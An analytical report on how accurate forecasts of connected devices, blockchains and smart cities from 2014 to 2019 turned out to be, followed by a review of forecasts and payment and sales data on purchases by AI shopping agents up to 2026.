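| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | A few thousand among nearly 300 million vehicles | False |
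| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | No patient had received one | False |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | Auditors used AI tools, but people still ran and signed the audits | False |
| First tax collected through a blockchain | 73.1% | Ohio let businesses pay tax in bitcoin from 2018 | True |
| Appliances receive over half of homes' internet traffic | 69.9% | Video alone took more than half | False |
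| More trips by shared car than by private car worldwide | 67.2% | Private cars still made far more trips | False |
| First city of over 50,000 people without traffic lights | 63.7% | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already had none in 2015 | True |
| Blockchains hold 10% of world GDP | 57.9% | 2.6% or 0.3%, depending on what counts | False |
| First AI machine on a corporate board | 45.2% | Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board in 2025 | True |

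Of the 21 events, three happened, 15 did not, and three are undecidable. Excluding the undecidable events, the hit rate is 3 out of 18, or 17%. If all three had happened, it would be 6 out of 21, or 29%. The shares in the table average 77%, so a reader who treated them as probabilities would have expected about 16 events to happen.

The three successes are not very impressive either. Fewer than ten businesses used Ohio's bitcoin scheme before the state suspended it in 2019. Thimphu counts as the city without traffic lights, but police officers direct its traffic by hand. The Forum listed that forecast under "smart cities", so it presumably meant a city where software directs the traffic.

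Respondents did worst on the events they were most confident about. More than 80% expected each of the first eleven events in the table, and none of those clearly came true. On average, 61% of respondents expected the events that came true, compared with 79% for the events that did not. Most respondents expected all but one of the events by 2025, and that one happened. If each majority view counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the majority was right about 2 of the 18 events.

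The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecast about connected clothes adds 0.912², or 0.83, to the sum, while the blockchain tax adds (0.731 − 1)², or 0.07. The score for the 18 decided events is 0.56, more than twice the score for always saying 50%. Saying 77% for every event would have scored 0.51, so the differences between the shares made the score slightly worse. The score for all 21 events would be between 0.48 and 0.58, depending on how the three undecidable ones turned out.

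The score of 0.56 is a little unfair to the respondents, who gave dates rather than probabilities. Most of them could expect an event by 2025 without being very sure of it. The score therefore measures how wrong readers would have been if they had treated the share of respondents expecting an event as its probability. The hit rate is poor, and it doesn't depend on that assumption.

The 18 outcomes were also not independent. The forecasts about storage, digital presence, smartphones and internet access all failed largely because about a quarter of the world was still offline. Counting those four as one failure would raise the hit rate to 3 out of 15, or 20%. The Forum noted in 2015 that 43% of people were online and that three quarters were expected to be "in only a few years", but it took ten years to reach that share.

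The type of event mattered much more. Eight of the 21 forecasts were about the first example of something, such as the first printed liver. Three of the five that can be decided came true. The other 13 forecasts required a large number or share, such as 10% of glasses or 90% of people, and all of them failed.

### Gartner's ten predictions of October 2015

Gartner's forecast that software agents would take part in 5% of transactions was one of ten it published together. As a set, the ten are much harder to grade than the Forum's forecasts.

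| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines write 20% of business content by 2018 | No agreed definition of business content, and no count | Undecidable |
| Six billion things request support by 2018 | No definition of a request | Undecidable |
| Software agents outside human control join in 5% of transactions by 2020 | Far below 5% on Gartner's own definition | False |
| "Robo-bosses" supervise over 3 million workers by 2018 | Uber's software assigned work to 3.9 million drivers and tracked their ratings | True |
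| 20% of smart buildings suffer digital vandalism by the end of 2018 | No count of buildings or attacks | Undecidable |
| 45% of the fastest-growing companies have more smart machines than employees by 2018 | No definition of an "instance" of a smart machine | Undecidable |
| Customer assistants recognise people by face and voice across companies by the end of 2018 | No statement of how many assistants or customers | Undecidable |
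| Two million employees must wear health trackers by 2018 | No count | Undecidable |
| Smart agents handle 40% of mobile interactions by 2020, and the "postapp era" begins to dominate | People downloaded apps more than 200 billion times in 2020, a record | False |
| Customers are to blame for 95% of cloud security failures through 2020 | No rule for assigning blame, and many failures stay secret | Undecidable |

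One of the three decided predictions came true, but three cases are too few for a useful hit rate. It is more informative that seven of the ten are undecidable. The one about health trackers is clear enough that a survey of employers could have tested it. Others could not have been checked even with unlimited access to company records. For example, a company that runs one chatbot on 50 servers could be counted as having one smart machine or 50.

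The explanation of the last prediction contains an eleventh. Gartner expected that by 2018 half of companies with more than 1,000 users would have a cloud access security broker, software that monitors employees' use of cloud services. Late that year, Gartner estimated that fewer than 20% of large companies had one, so the ratio of estimated to predicted use was less than 0.4. This forecast was wrong, and it could be checked because it named a product and a type of customer.

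A vague prediction may also seem to come true because its words come back into fashion. Gartner's separate list of technology trends for 2016 included "autonomous agents and things". An online review of that list by ttu, in *Autonomous Agents and Things*, gave the entry two points out of five. The AI agents that arrived in 2024 and 2025 matched the name, but they were software, and Gartner had mostly described robots and vehicles.

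### Studies of older forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of experts grade the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, later reviewed Albright's grading and found the method reasonable.

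Two larger studies used a stricter test of timing. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied this test to about 300 forecasts. Carie Mullins, a co-author of that study, later used the test for Open Philanthropy in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Of the 423 forecasts analysed, all made at least ten years ahead and on subjects from farming to space travel, 152 were successes.

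*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported far better results. Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 statements about military technology in 2020, taken from five sources published around the 1990s, including a novel. The graders could give partial credit. A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally.

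In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made predictions too vague to score.

*Why Most Tech Predictions Fail in the Same 4 Ways* covers the most similar period. In it, Gupta judged that 87% of 214 dated predictions from 2014 to 2024 had failed. This is weak evidence because one person chose and graded the predictions for a personal blog.

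| Study | Forecasts | Test | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, for 2000 | Good and timely, according to a panel | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 on many subjects, at least ten years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 36%, or 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, for 2020 | A working system exists | 76% |
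| Luu | 59 by Kurzweil | True as written | 7% |
| Gupta | 214 on technology, 2014 to 2024 | One blogger's judgement | 13% |

The choice of test probably explains part of the gap between these results. Kott and Perconti chose not to measure adoption because it depends on markets and wars as well as on the technology. By a generous count, 19 of the Forum's 21 tipping points involved something that existed in working form by 2025, such as connected jackets, smart glasses, driverless taxis and 3D-printed shoes. The exceptions were the implantable phone and the printed liver. The Forum's survey would therefore score about 90% on Kott and Perconti's test, rather than 17%.

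Kott and Perconti's test is reasonable for an army deciding what to research, but companies that bought software for billions of connected devices needed those devices to be in use. Older evidence also suggests that adoption and its consequences are harder to predict than inventions. Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* that less than half of American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

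Accuracy also depends on the subject. According to Kott and Perconti, Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's own figures were 87% for information technologies and 65% for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright attributed the difference to a steady trend that forecasters could extend, since computers had been getting cheaper and more powerful for years by 1967. Connected devices and blockchains are information technologies too, but forecasts about them were much less accurate. Cheaper chips made it possible to connect a washing machine, but owners had little reason to do it.

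### How far ahead, and by what method

Fye and colleagues found that short-range forecasts were more accurate, with success rates of 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Mullins, however, found no further decline after ten years. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 37% beyond that. This is partly because the test allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still succeed, while a five-year forecast can miss by only 18 months.

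Most forecasts of connected devices looked less than ten years ahead, so Fye and colleagues' results would suggest a success rate of nearly 40%. By the 30% test, only 3 of the 17 forecasts (18%) succeeded. All three were for 2025, two from GSMA Intelligence and one from IoT Analytics.

Method made a larger difference in Mullins's study, where forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. Mullins had found a similar advantage for trends in a 2012 study for the US Defense Department, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). But nearly all of the expert forecasts in the 2018 study came from one 1964 RAND report, so the gap may reflect that report more than expert forecasting in general. Fye and colleagues also found that experts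 were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Mullins concluded that every method beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time, but the statistics don't support this for expert opinion. Experts scored 17% in this part of the analysis. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing unless there was strong evidence that it was worse. There were too few forecasts to rule out bad luck as the reason for the experts' low score, so Mullins counted expert opinion as having passed the test.

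Extending a trend also requires a good starting figure and a reason for the trend to continue. Evans forecast 50 billion devices by extending a trend from a starting figure that was too high. Luu found that Kurzweil often went wrong by assuming that exponential growth would continue or speed up. The more accurate predictors in Luu's review, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, knew their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes. Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9, but Luu chose him from memory as someone with a good record, so his score can't be taken as typical of programmers.

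The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. A high hit rate like his can come from choosing easy questions. Someone who had bet against all 13 of the Forum's numerical forecasts would have won every time without knowing much about any of them.

### How selection and grading distort the rates

People remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion connected devices became famous, while hardly anyone noticed its lower forecast in 2015. A sample of well-known forecasts therefore probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. The press also favors bold forecasts. Quartz's *Survey* opened its coverage of the Forum's results with an implanted phone, a blockchain tax audit, a self-driving car and a robot-run pharmacy. The opening left out internet access, which came fairly close to its target.

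Leaving out vague forecasts probably raises the measured hit rate, because a forecaster who is clear about what will happen may also have thought harder about it. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to assess, and Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts. A grader who dropped the undecidable predictions from Gartner's ten without saying so would report a hit rate of 33% and hide that it came from three cases.

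The largest distortion may come from who does the grading. The futurist Hines reported that he, his colleagues and another futurist were about 67% accurate by their own assessment. Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy for his predictions, while Luu put the figure at 7%. Even independent graders can disagree about the same predictions. Luu describes a project in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale. Of all the votes cast, 12% were "true", but when the votes for each prediction are averaged, only 3 of the 105 are close enough to "true" to count.

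Forecasts that were already true when made are also hard to grade. Mullins found one from 1964 that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. The researchers assumed that they had misunderstood such forecasts. A grader could instead count them as hits, as with Thimphu's lack of traffic lights, or exclude them. Excluding Thimphu would make the Forum's hit rate 2 out of 17, or 12%.

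Mullins also reported that events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. That finding covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, because the other 187 had no event date to compare. Some of those 187 predicted that a situation would stay the same, but if even half of the rest were counted as late, late events would outnumber early ones.

A hit rate doesn't count developments that forecasters failed to mention, which Kott and Perconti regard as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. None of the Forum's 21 events involved a computer program that could hold a conversation or write an essay, yet hundreds of millions of people were using such programs by 2025.

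### Base rates for connected devices and blockchains

The table below combines three groups of numerical forecasts: the 17 for connected devices, IDC's 2015 and 2017 forecasts of IoT spending in 2020, and the Forum's forecasts of 13 events that required a large number or share. It leaves out McKinsey's forecasts of value because they were ranges, which are easier to hit than single numbers. The rate for forecasts of first examples is based on the Forum's other events.

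| Question | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the quantity move in the predicted direction? | 31 | 30, or 97% |
| Did it reach at least 80% of the forecast by the target date? | 32 | 7, or 22% |
| Did it reach the full forecast by the target date? | 32 | None |
| Did it reach the full forecast within 30% of the horizon? | 19 | 3, or 16% |
| Did a first example appear by the target date? | 5 | 3, or 60% |
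| What was the typical ratio of outcome to forecast? | 19 | Median 0.56, with the middle half between 0.43 and 0.80 |
| What was the typical slip? | 17 | Median 6 years |

The direction rate leaves out the forecast about appliances' share of home internet traffic, because nobody seems to have tracked it. The one forecast that got the direction wrong was about free storage, which became less generous after Google ended unlimited free photo storage in 2021. The 97% direction rate is less impressive than it looks, because most of these quantities were already growing when the forecasters wrote. Forecasts that a new system would replace an old one were riskier. IBM expected devices to take over work from central servers, but the largest cloud companies gained share.

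A forecast that gets only the direction right can still be useful. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast doesn't have to be accurate to be successful. A chip maker that prepared for more connected devices in 2015 made a sound decision even if it ignored the numbers, but a start-up made an unsound one if it borrowed enough money to serve 50 billion devices.

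None of the 32 forecasts in the sample reached its full amount on time, but a similar forecast could still come true. Laplace's rule, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a chance of 1 in 34, or about 3%. The true rate could be higher. If it were 9%, 32 independent forecasts would still all fail about one time in twenty. These forecasts were far from independent, because the firms read one another's work and several of the Forum's events depended on the same growth in internet access. A starting estimate of 5% to 10% seems reasonable for a new forecast of this type.

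Suppose a research firm predicts that 200 million connected locks will be in use five years from now. The median ratio suggests about 112 million, and the middle half of past ratios gives 86 million to 160 million. The full 200 million would typically arrive about six years late. Specific evidence about locks, such as a law that requires them or several years of sales that match the predicted growth, should change these figures. One reason not to apply the median mechanically is that three of the four forecasts for 2025 reached at least 84% of the predicted amount.

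## Forecasts of buying and selling by AI agents, and the record so far

Several firms that forecast the machine economy now forecast purchases by AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, such as finding a winter coat for under $100 and ordering it. Most of the forecasts are for 2028 or 2030, so it is too early to grade them, but payment records and sales data give some idea of how much agents were buying in 2026.

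### The current forecasts

*The agentic commerce opportunity*, a McKinsey report by Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025), estimated that agents could handle up to $1 trillion of US retail by 2030. The same month, Gartner made an even larger forecast for purchases between businesses. Gartner (2025) had sounded more cautious in June, predicting that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects. Gartner (2026) forecast the number of agents in its latest yearly list.

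| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Schumacher and colleagues, October 2025 | $900 billion to $1 trillion in the US and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide by 2030 | Sales of consumer goods that agents "orchestrate", without services or business purchases |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 90% of buying between businesses by 2028, worth over $15 trillion | Buying that agents "intermediate", with no further definition |
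| Gartner, October 2025 | 20% of monetary transactions by 2030 | Payments that can carry programmed terms and conditions |
| Gartner, June 2025 | At least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 | Decisions that agents make autonomously, up from none in 2024 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Over 40% of AI agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 | Projects of every kind, including those that buy nothing |
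| Gartner, September 2026 | More than 10 billion agents by the end of 2030 | Autonomous agents created by people, companies and governments |

McKinsey's forecast doesn't require agents to buy things without human approval. In the shopping trip that Schumacher and colleagues describe, the agent shows the customer a few options for "review and approval" before it pays. They call their figures "early estimations" and base them on US Census data and forecasts of adoption rates.

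Other forecasts for the US are much lower. MetaRouter's *The Agentic Commerce Opportunity for Retailers*, a software vendor's guide, cites $190–385 billion from Morgan Stanley and $300–500 billion from Bain, both for 2030. The guide describes the projections as converging, although McKinsey's highest figure is five times Morgan Stanley's lowest. Morgan Stanley and Bain also give their forecasts as shares of online retail, and those shares imply total US online sales of $1.9–2 trillion in 2030. McKinsey's forecast would require agents to handle about half of that, unless some of their sales happen in physical shops.

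McKinsey has not lowered its estimate. McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce* repeats the figure of $3 trillion to $5 trillion for the commerce that agents "could mediate" even in moderate scenarios. According to Customer Experience Dive, a 2026 report by McKinsey and ICSC, a trade body for shopping centres, repeats the figure of $1 trillion for the US.

Gartner's two figures for business purchasing are hard to reconcile. If $15 trillion is 90% of the total, businesses will buy only about $17 trillion from one another in 2028. That is a seventh of current world GDP, but actual purchases between businesses are closer to all of world GDP. Gartner may have meant a narrower market, or 90% of the number of purchases, not of their value.

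Gartner forecast that programmable payments would make AI agents true economic actors, but it expected programmable money to meet obstacles, including security flaws and incompatible standards. It warned that the lack of common standards would "prevent AI agents and machine customers from acting as true economic actors".

Gartner's cancellation forecast is compatible with rapid growth, because the surviving projects could expand. Gartner thought most projects in mid-2025 were early experiments driven by hype. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did, and that many others had renamed chatbots or older automation tools. It didn't say whether the 40% of projects it expected to be cancelled included any started after June 2025.

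The forecast of 10 billion agents is about congestion in public services. Gartner expects agents to find benefits their users qualify for and flood governments with claims. Ten billion is more than one agent per person, but the total depends heavily on what counts as an agent. A company whose software starts a new agent for each task and deletes it afterwards could create thousands in a day. The September 2026 list has no prediction about purchases by agents, so it does not repeat or withdraw the $15 trillion forecast.

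### How software pays through x402

The best public data on payments by software comes from x402, a set of rules for paying over the web with stablecoins. The crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare developed it, and it launched in May 2025. The name refers to 402, a web status code meaning "Payment Required" that engineers reserved in 1997. According to Visa, websites rarely used the code because card fees were too high for small payments.

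Suppose an agent is preparing a market report and needs a company's accounts, which a data seller offers for 5 cents.

1. The agent requests the accounts from the seller's server.
2. The server returns code 402 and the price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for 5 cents, using the key to a digital wallet, and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A company called a facilitator verifies the authorisation, submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee.
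5. The server sends the accounts.

If the agent can use the key by itself, this is a machine purchase. Some wallets don't allow that. In May 2026, Coinbase's Base network launched a tool that lets an agent propose an x402 payment, but the user has to approve it. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that each approval takes 5 to 15 seconds. If the user's time is worth $25 an hour, each approval costs 3 to 10 cents, which could be more than the accounts cost.

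x402 does not require the buyer to be an AI agent. A simple script that downloads the same file every night can follow the same five steps, and its payments leave the same kind of record on the blockchain.

### Who authorises a payment and who is liable

Competing schemes differ mostly in how a person gives an agent permission to buy. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for purchases inside a chat. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records permission in signed "mandates". Visa and Mastercard have added ways to identify agents and limit their spending. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026 for payments between programs.

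| Scheme | Who authorises the payment | Who is liable for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Software with access to a wallet's key | No built-in rule, and the wallet's owner may be unknown |
| ACP | The shopper, who confirms the order in the chat | The merchant handles refunds and disputes as in other online sales |
| AP2 | The shopper, who signs for a specific basket or sets limits in advance | The signed record is evidence, but it doesn't decide who bears the loss |
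| Visa and Mastercard | The cardholder, who sets limits for an identified agent | Card dispute rules, which were written for human buyers |
| MPP | The user or company that funds a session, in which the agent can make many payments | Depends on whether the money moves by card or stablecoin |

Under AP2, a shopper could sign a mandate to buy one pair of running shoes before Friday for no more than $90. The record proves that the agent exceeded its authority if it pays $120, but only that it followed the instructions if it pays $85 for shoes that turn out to be uncomfortable. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps a similar record of what the user allowed and what the agent did.

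Visa acknowledges that the law is unsettled. When an agent buys the wrong thing, or a malicious message tricks it into spending money, responsibility could fall on the user, the company running the agent, the developer of the AI model or the merchant. Existing dispute procedures also rely on the buyer being able to point to a clear order. An agent that makes thousands of payments an hour, some of them to other agents, may leave no such order to dispute.

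### How much of the money comes from agents

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, totaling $52.7 million. The average payment was about 26 cents, and 99.6% of the money moved in the stablecoin USDC.

Hodge then removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, just under half the total. Much of it still came from ordinary scripts, so Hodge used two tests to estimate the share from agents.

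The looser test counts any payer that could plausibly be an agent. A facilitator must have submitted the payments, and the amounts must vary and average less than a dollar. Payers that met these conditions accounted for $1.9 million, or 7.5% of the $25.62 million. The stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Payers that passed this test accounted for about $154,000, or 0.6% of the total.

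Those totals average roughly $120,000 and $10,000 a month over sixteen months. Hodge also reports that agents moved about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which is close to the stricter estimate. Counting the full $52.7 million as spending by agents would overstate their spending by a factor of 27 to 340.

The tests may miss many real agents. Hodge assumed that an agent would try different services, while a script would keep paying the same price to the same one. An agent that buys the same 5-cent data feed every morning therefore looks like a script, as does an agent whose purchases average $2. The earlier filters would also remove an agent that bought only from a new seller with nine customers. The looser test could also count some scripts as agents, because a script that buys data by the megabyte pays a different amount each time.

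x402 records also omit purchases that agents make by card or through their owner's account with a supplier, which is a larger gap. Companies usually pay for online data and computing through accounts billed monthly, which an agent can use without making a separate payment each time. Hodge's figures therefore measure agents' use of x402 and are little evidence of what agents buy by other means.

Visa's total for x402 is much smaller, at $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments. It comes from the data company Artemis, stops on 21 April 2026, and excludes payments that Artemis identified as tests or fake trading. Hodge's $25.62 million is the fairer comparison because it also excludes suspicious traffic. If Visa's total had kept growing at its average rate up to April, it would have reached about $21 million by the time Hodge published in September. Differences in filtering and coverage could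 explain the remaining gap of about $5 million.

The payment counts are less trustworthy than the dollar totals. CryptoSlate, which also used filtered data from Artemis, gives a monthly peak of 4.85 million payments, in December 2025. Twelve months at that peak would total 58 million, about half of Visa's figure. For February 2026, CryptoSlate's numbers imply some 230,000 payments, but Grant (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Traffic on Coinbase’s Protocol Has Yet to Accelerate*, reported an average of 131,000 a day, or 3.7 million for the month. Even on the busiest day, the traffic seemed to consist entirely of tests. Visa also describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", but its own totals give an average of nearly 14 cents.

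Much of the money paid had little to do with agents buying things. Hodge found that in late 2025 many payments looked like purchases of newly issued joke tokens, and that there was also a burst of spending on one AI analysis service. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract. Spending on AI services returned in mid-2026.

### Shopping inside a chatbot

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. By March 2026 it was closing the service. Forrester found US adoption had stayed low. Walmart said shoppers were a third as likely to buy a product inside the chat as when they clicked through to its website.

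Instant Checkout failed despite ChatGPT's large audience, which was 900 million weekly users in February 2026. But the failure is weak evidence about machine purchases, because a person still confirmed each order. Walmart then tried putting its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. In a pilot, Sparky's users bought at about 70% of the rate of people on Walmart's website, according to a report cited by Forrester. OpenAI shifted to helping people find products, and most merchants with apps in ChatGPT send customers to their own sites to pay.

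Chinese consumers seem much more willing to buy through a chatbot. Alipay announced in February 2026 that its AI payment service had handled 120 million transactions, mainly for food and drink that people ordered through Alibaba's Qwen app. Visa counted slightly fewer x402 payments, and food orders are better evidence of real buying than test payments of a few cents. Alibaba's rules also let an agent pay later if conditions set by the user are met, but Forrester doesn't report how many of the 120 million payments were made this way.

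American and European card companies were still at the pilot stage. In December 2025, Visa announced that agents had completed hundreds of secure transactions with its partners. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they described as Europe's first live payment by an AI agent. Mastercard said this was not a commercial launch.

Surveys suggest that shoppers are more willing to let AI agents help them choose than to let them make the decision to buy. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates for its *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa company commissioned. It found that 56% would let an agent search and compare products, 44% would let it prepare a purchase for their approval, 35% would give it access to saved payment details, and only 6% would give it full autonomy.

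The same survey reports that 61% of consumers are ready to let agents make purchases today with the right safeguards and benefits. This figure appears to count everyone who accepted at least one of eleven conditions, such as a 24-hour right to cancel or a price below a set limit. No more than 22% accepted any single condition. A forecaster could use either 6% or 61% as the share of willing customers, but neither measures how many people would set up an agent and let it spend. In the US, 31% said they would never allow automatic ordering.

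### The 2026 holiday season

Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, 9.5% more than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Visits to shops' websites from AI services rose 91%. Adobe counts these visits when a person clicks a link, so the figure would not include an agent that found and bought a product without anyone clicking.

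Visitors from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% in 2025, and they brought in 103% more revenue per visit, up from 35%. If revenue from other visits stayed the same, these figures imply that AI referrals produced nearly three times as much revenue as a year earlier. Some of those shoppers had probably almost decided what to buy before they clicked, so not every sale can be attributed to the AI service.

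Growth in referrals has slowed, as one would expect from a larger base. Adobe's two-year increase of 1,373% implies that visits grew about 670% in the year to Cyber Monday 2025, then 91% in the following year. Adobe's announcement gives social media's share of revenue (4.5%) but not AI's, so these growth rates can't be converted into dollars.

Before Cyber Week, Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) reported the same forecast under a headline about "AI-Driven Sales", which makes it sound as though the shoppers would not have bought anything without AI.

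Most of that $75.8 billion can't be the result of new shopping agents. Salesforce expected AI-influenced sales to grow 13% and all online sales to grow 6%, so the AI share would have been about 20% the year before. It also reported that visits from AI services had risen 104%. If those visits produced most of the AI-influenced sales, the total should have been growing much faster than 13%. Most of it probably comes from the product recommendations that online shops have shown customers for years.

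After Cyber Week, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers had started their shopping with AI. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* cited an earlier Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, in which 20% said AI was their first stop when shopping and 37% had tried a personal AI agent. These shares are substantial for such new technology, but shoppers who start with AI may still pay at an ordinary checkout.

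Salesforce's comparison of retailers is less persuasive. In its November forecast, the company said sales were growing seven times as fast at brands with shopping agents as at brands without them. The Agile Brand Guide later put the difference during Cyber Week at 69%. The two figures may cover different periods or groups. Retailers that can afford to add an agent early may also have been growing faster anyway.

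### Whether small volumes mean an early stage

Grant read the low x402 traffic as a sign that the market was young. The payment systems are new, and many sellers aren't ready for them. PYMNTS Intelligence found that only 15% of merchants had product data that agents could easily read. Stripe wrote in its annual letter that some people had "overhyped" agentic commerce too early, but that it could still be hugely important. Stripe placed the market in the first or second of five stages.

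Agents could also spread faster than online shopping did. Schumacher and colleagues point out that only 100 million people were online in 1999, compared with nearly 5.6 billion in 2025, and that agents can use existing websites and payment systems. AI models are also improving quickly, so an agent that struggled with a checkout page in 2025 may manage it easily a year later. The number of x402 payments in CryptoSlate's data rose 12.5-fold between February and May 2026.

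That increase looks less impressive because February was the low point after a collapse, and the May total of 2.89 million was still about 40% below December's. The value of payments was $1.19 million in May, 77% below its November peak. Fake or speculative traffic could have inflated the peak, so the fall doesn't prove that agents were buying less. But Hodge, who tried to separate agents from other traffic, also found that the number of agents peaked in mid-2026 and then fell, whereas a small market in an early stage should at least be growing fairly steadily.

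Better AI may not be enough to make agents buy much more. Models improved a great deal between the launch of Instant Checkout and late 2026, while purchases by agents through x402 stayed tiny. This suggests the obstacle is more likely to be trust, liability or a lack of things that people want agents to buy. Forrester expects payments between agents to become common first among businesses, where purchases are repetitive and software already handles much of the paperwork. That seems plausible, but no public count of such purchases exists to compare with Gartner's $15 trillion forecast.

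Even a boom in x402 payments would account for little of the retail spending that was forecast. CryptoSlate's most optimistic scenario has 30 million payments a month, which would total less than $190 million a year at the 52-cent average it reports. McKinsey's forecast depends on people letting agents handle ordinary shopping, so AI referrals are a better guide to whether it will come true.

If purchases through agents grew 91% a year, as referrals did in the year to Cyber Monday 2026, they would need to total about $68 billion in 2026 to reach $900 billion in 2030. If they nearly tripled every year, as revenue from referrals may have done, $13 billion in 2026 would be enough. Nobody has published a total for purchases that agents complete, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have closed Instant Checkout if Americans had been spending billions of dollars through it.

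## Which errors the forecasts about AI agents repeat

Nobody can grade most forecasts about AI agents before 2028, but readers can already check them for the mistakes that spoiled earlier forecasts. Six were common between 2014 and 2019:

1. An undefined unit. Nobody knows what to count, as with the "business value" that Gartner expected from blockchains.
2. Potential value reported as expected value. The GSMA did this when it put the top of McKinsey's range, $11 trillion, ahead of the range itself.
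3. Pilots and intentions read as use. Headlines described banks as adopting blockchains when the banks had only said they planned to.
4. Working technology taken for adoption. Gartner's forecast of 15 billion potential "machine customers" included devices that might never buy anything.
5. One technical design assumed to be necessary. IBM thought that billions of devices would need a blockchain, but ordinary servers coped.
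6. A forecaster who sells the product. Ericsson and Cisco forecast 50 billion connected devices while selling the equipment that would connect them.

### What the forecasts count

Gartner's forecast that 90% of buying between businesses will be "AI agent intermediated" by 2028 is the least clear about what is being counted. If a hospital needs gloves, an agent could compare suppliers and leave the choice to a manager, prepare an order for the manager to approve, or order and pay by itself. All three might count as intermediated, but only in the last does a machine make the purchase.

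People who repeated Gartner's forecast tended to choose a stronger reading. The trade news site Digital Commerce 360 wrote that AI was on track to "take over the majority of global business purchasing". The payments company Two went further in *AI Agents Will Run 90% of B2B Buying by 2028*, and advised sellers to make their credit terms readable by buyers' software. Gartner could turn out to be right about "intermediated" buying even if both stronger versions are wrong.

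Gartner (2025) also estimated in August that a third of "user experiences" would move from apps to "agentic front ends" by 2028. User experiences are hard to count, since someone who asks an agent for a restaurant and then opens a map might have had one or two. Gartner's similar forecast for 2020, that smart agents would start to displace mobile apps, had already failed.

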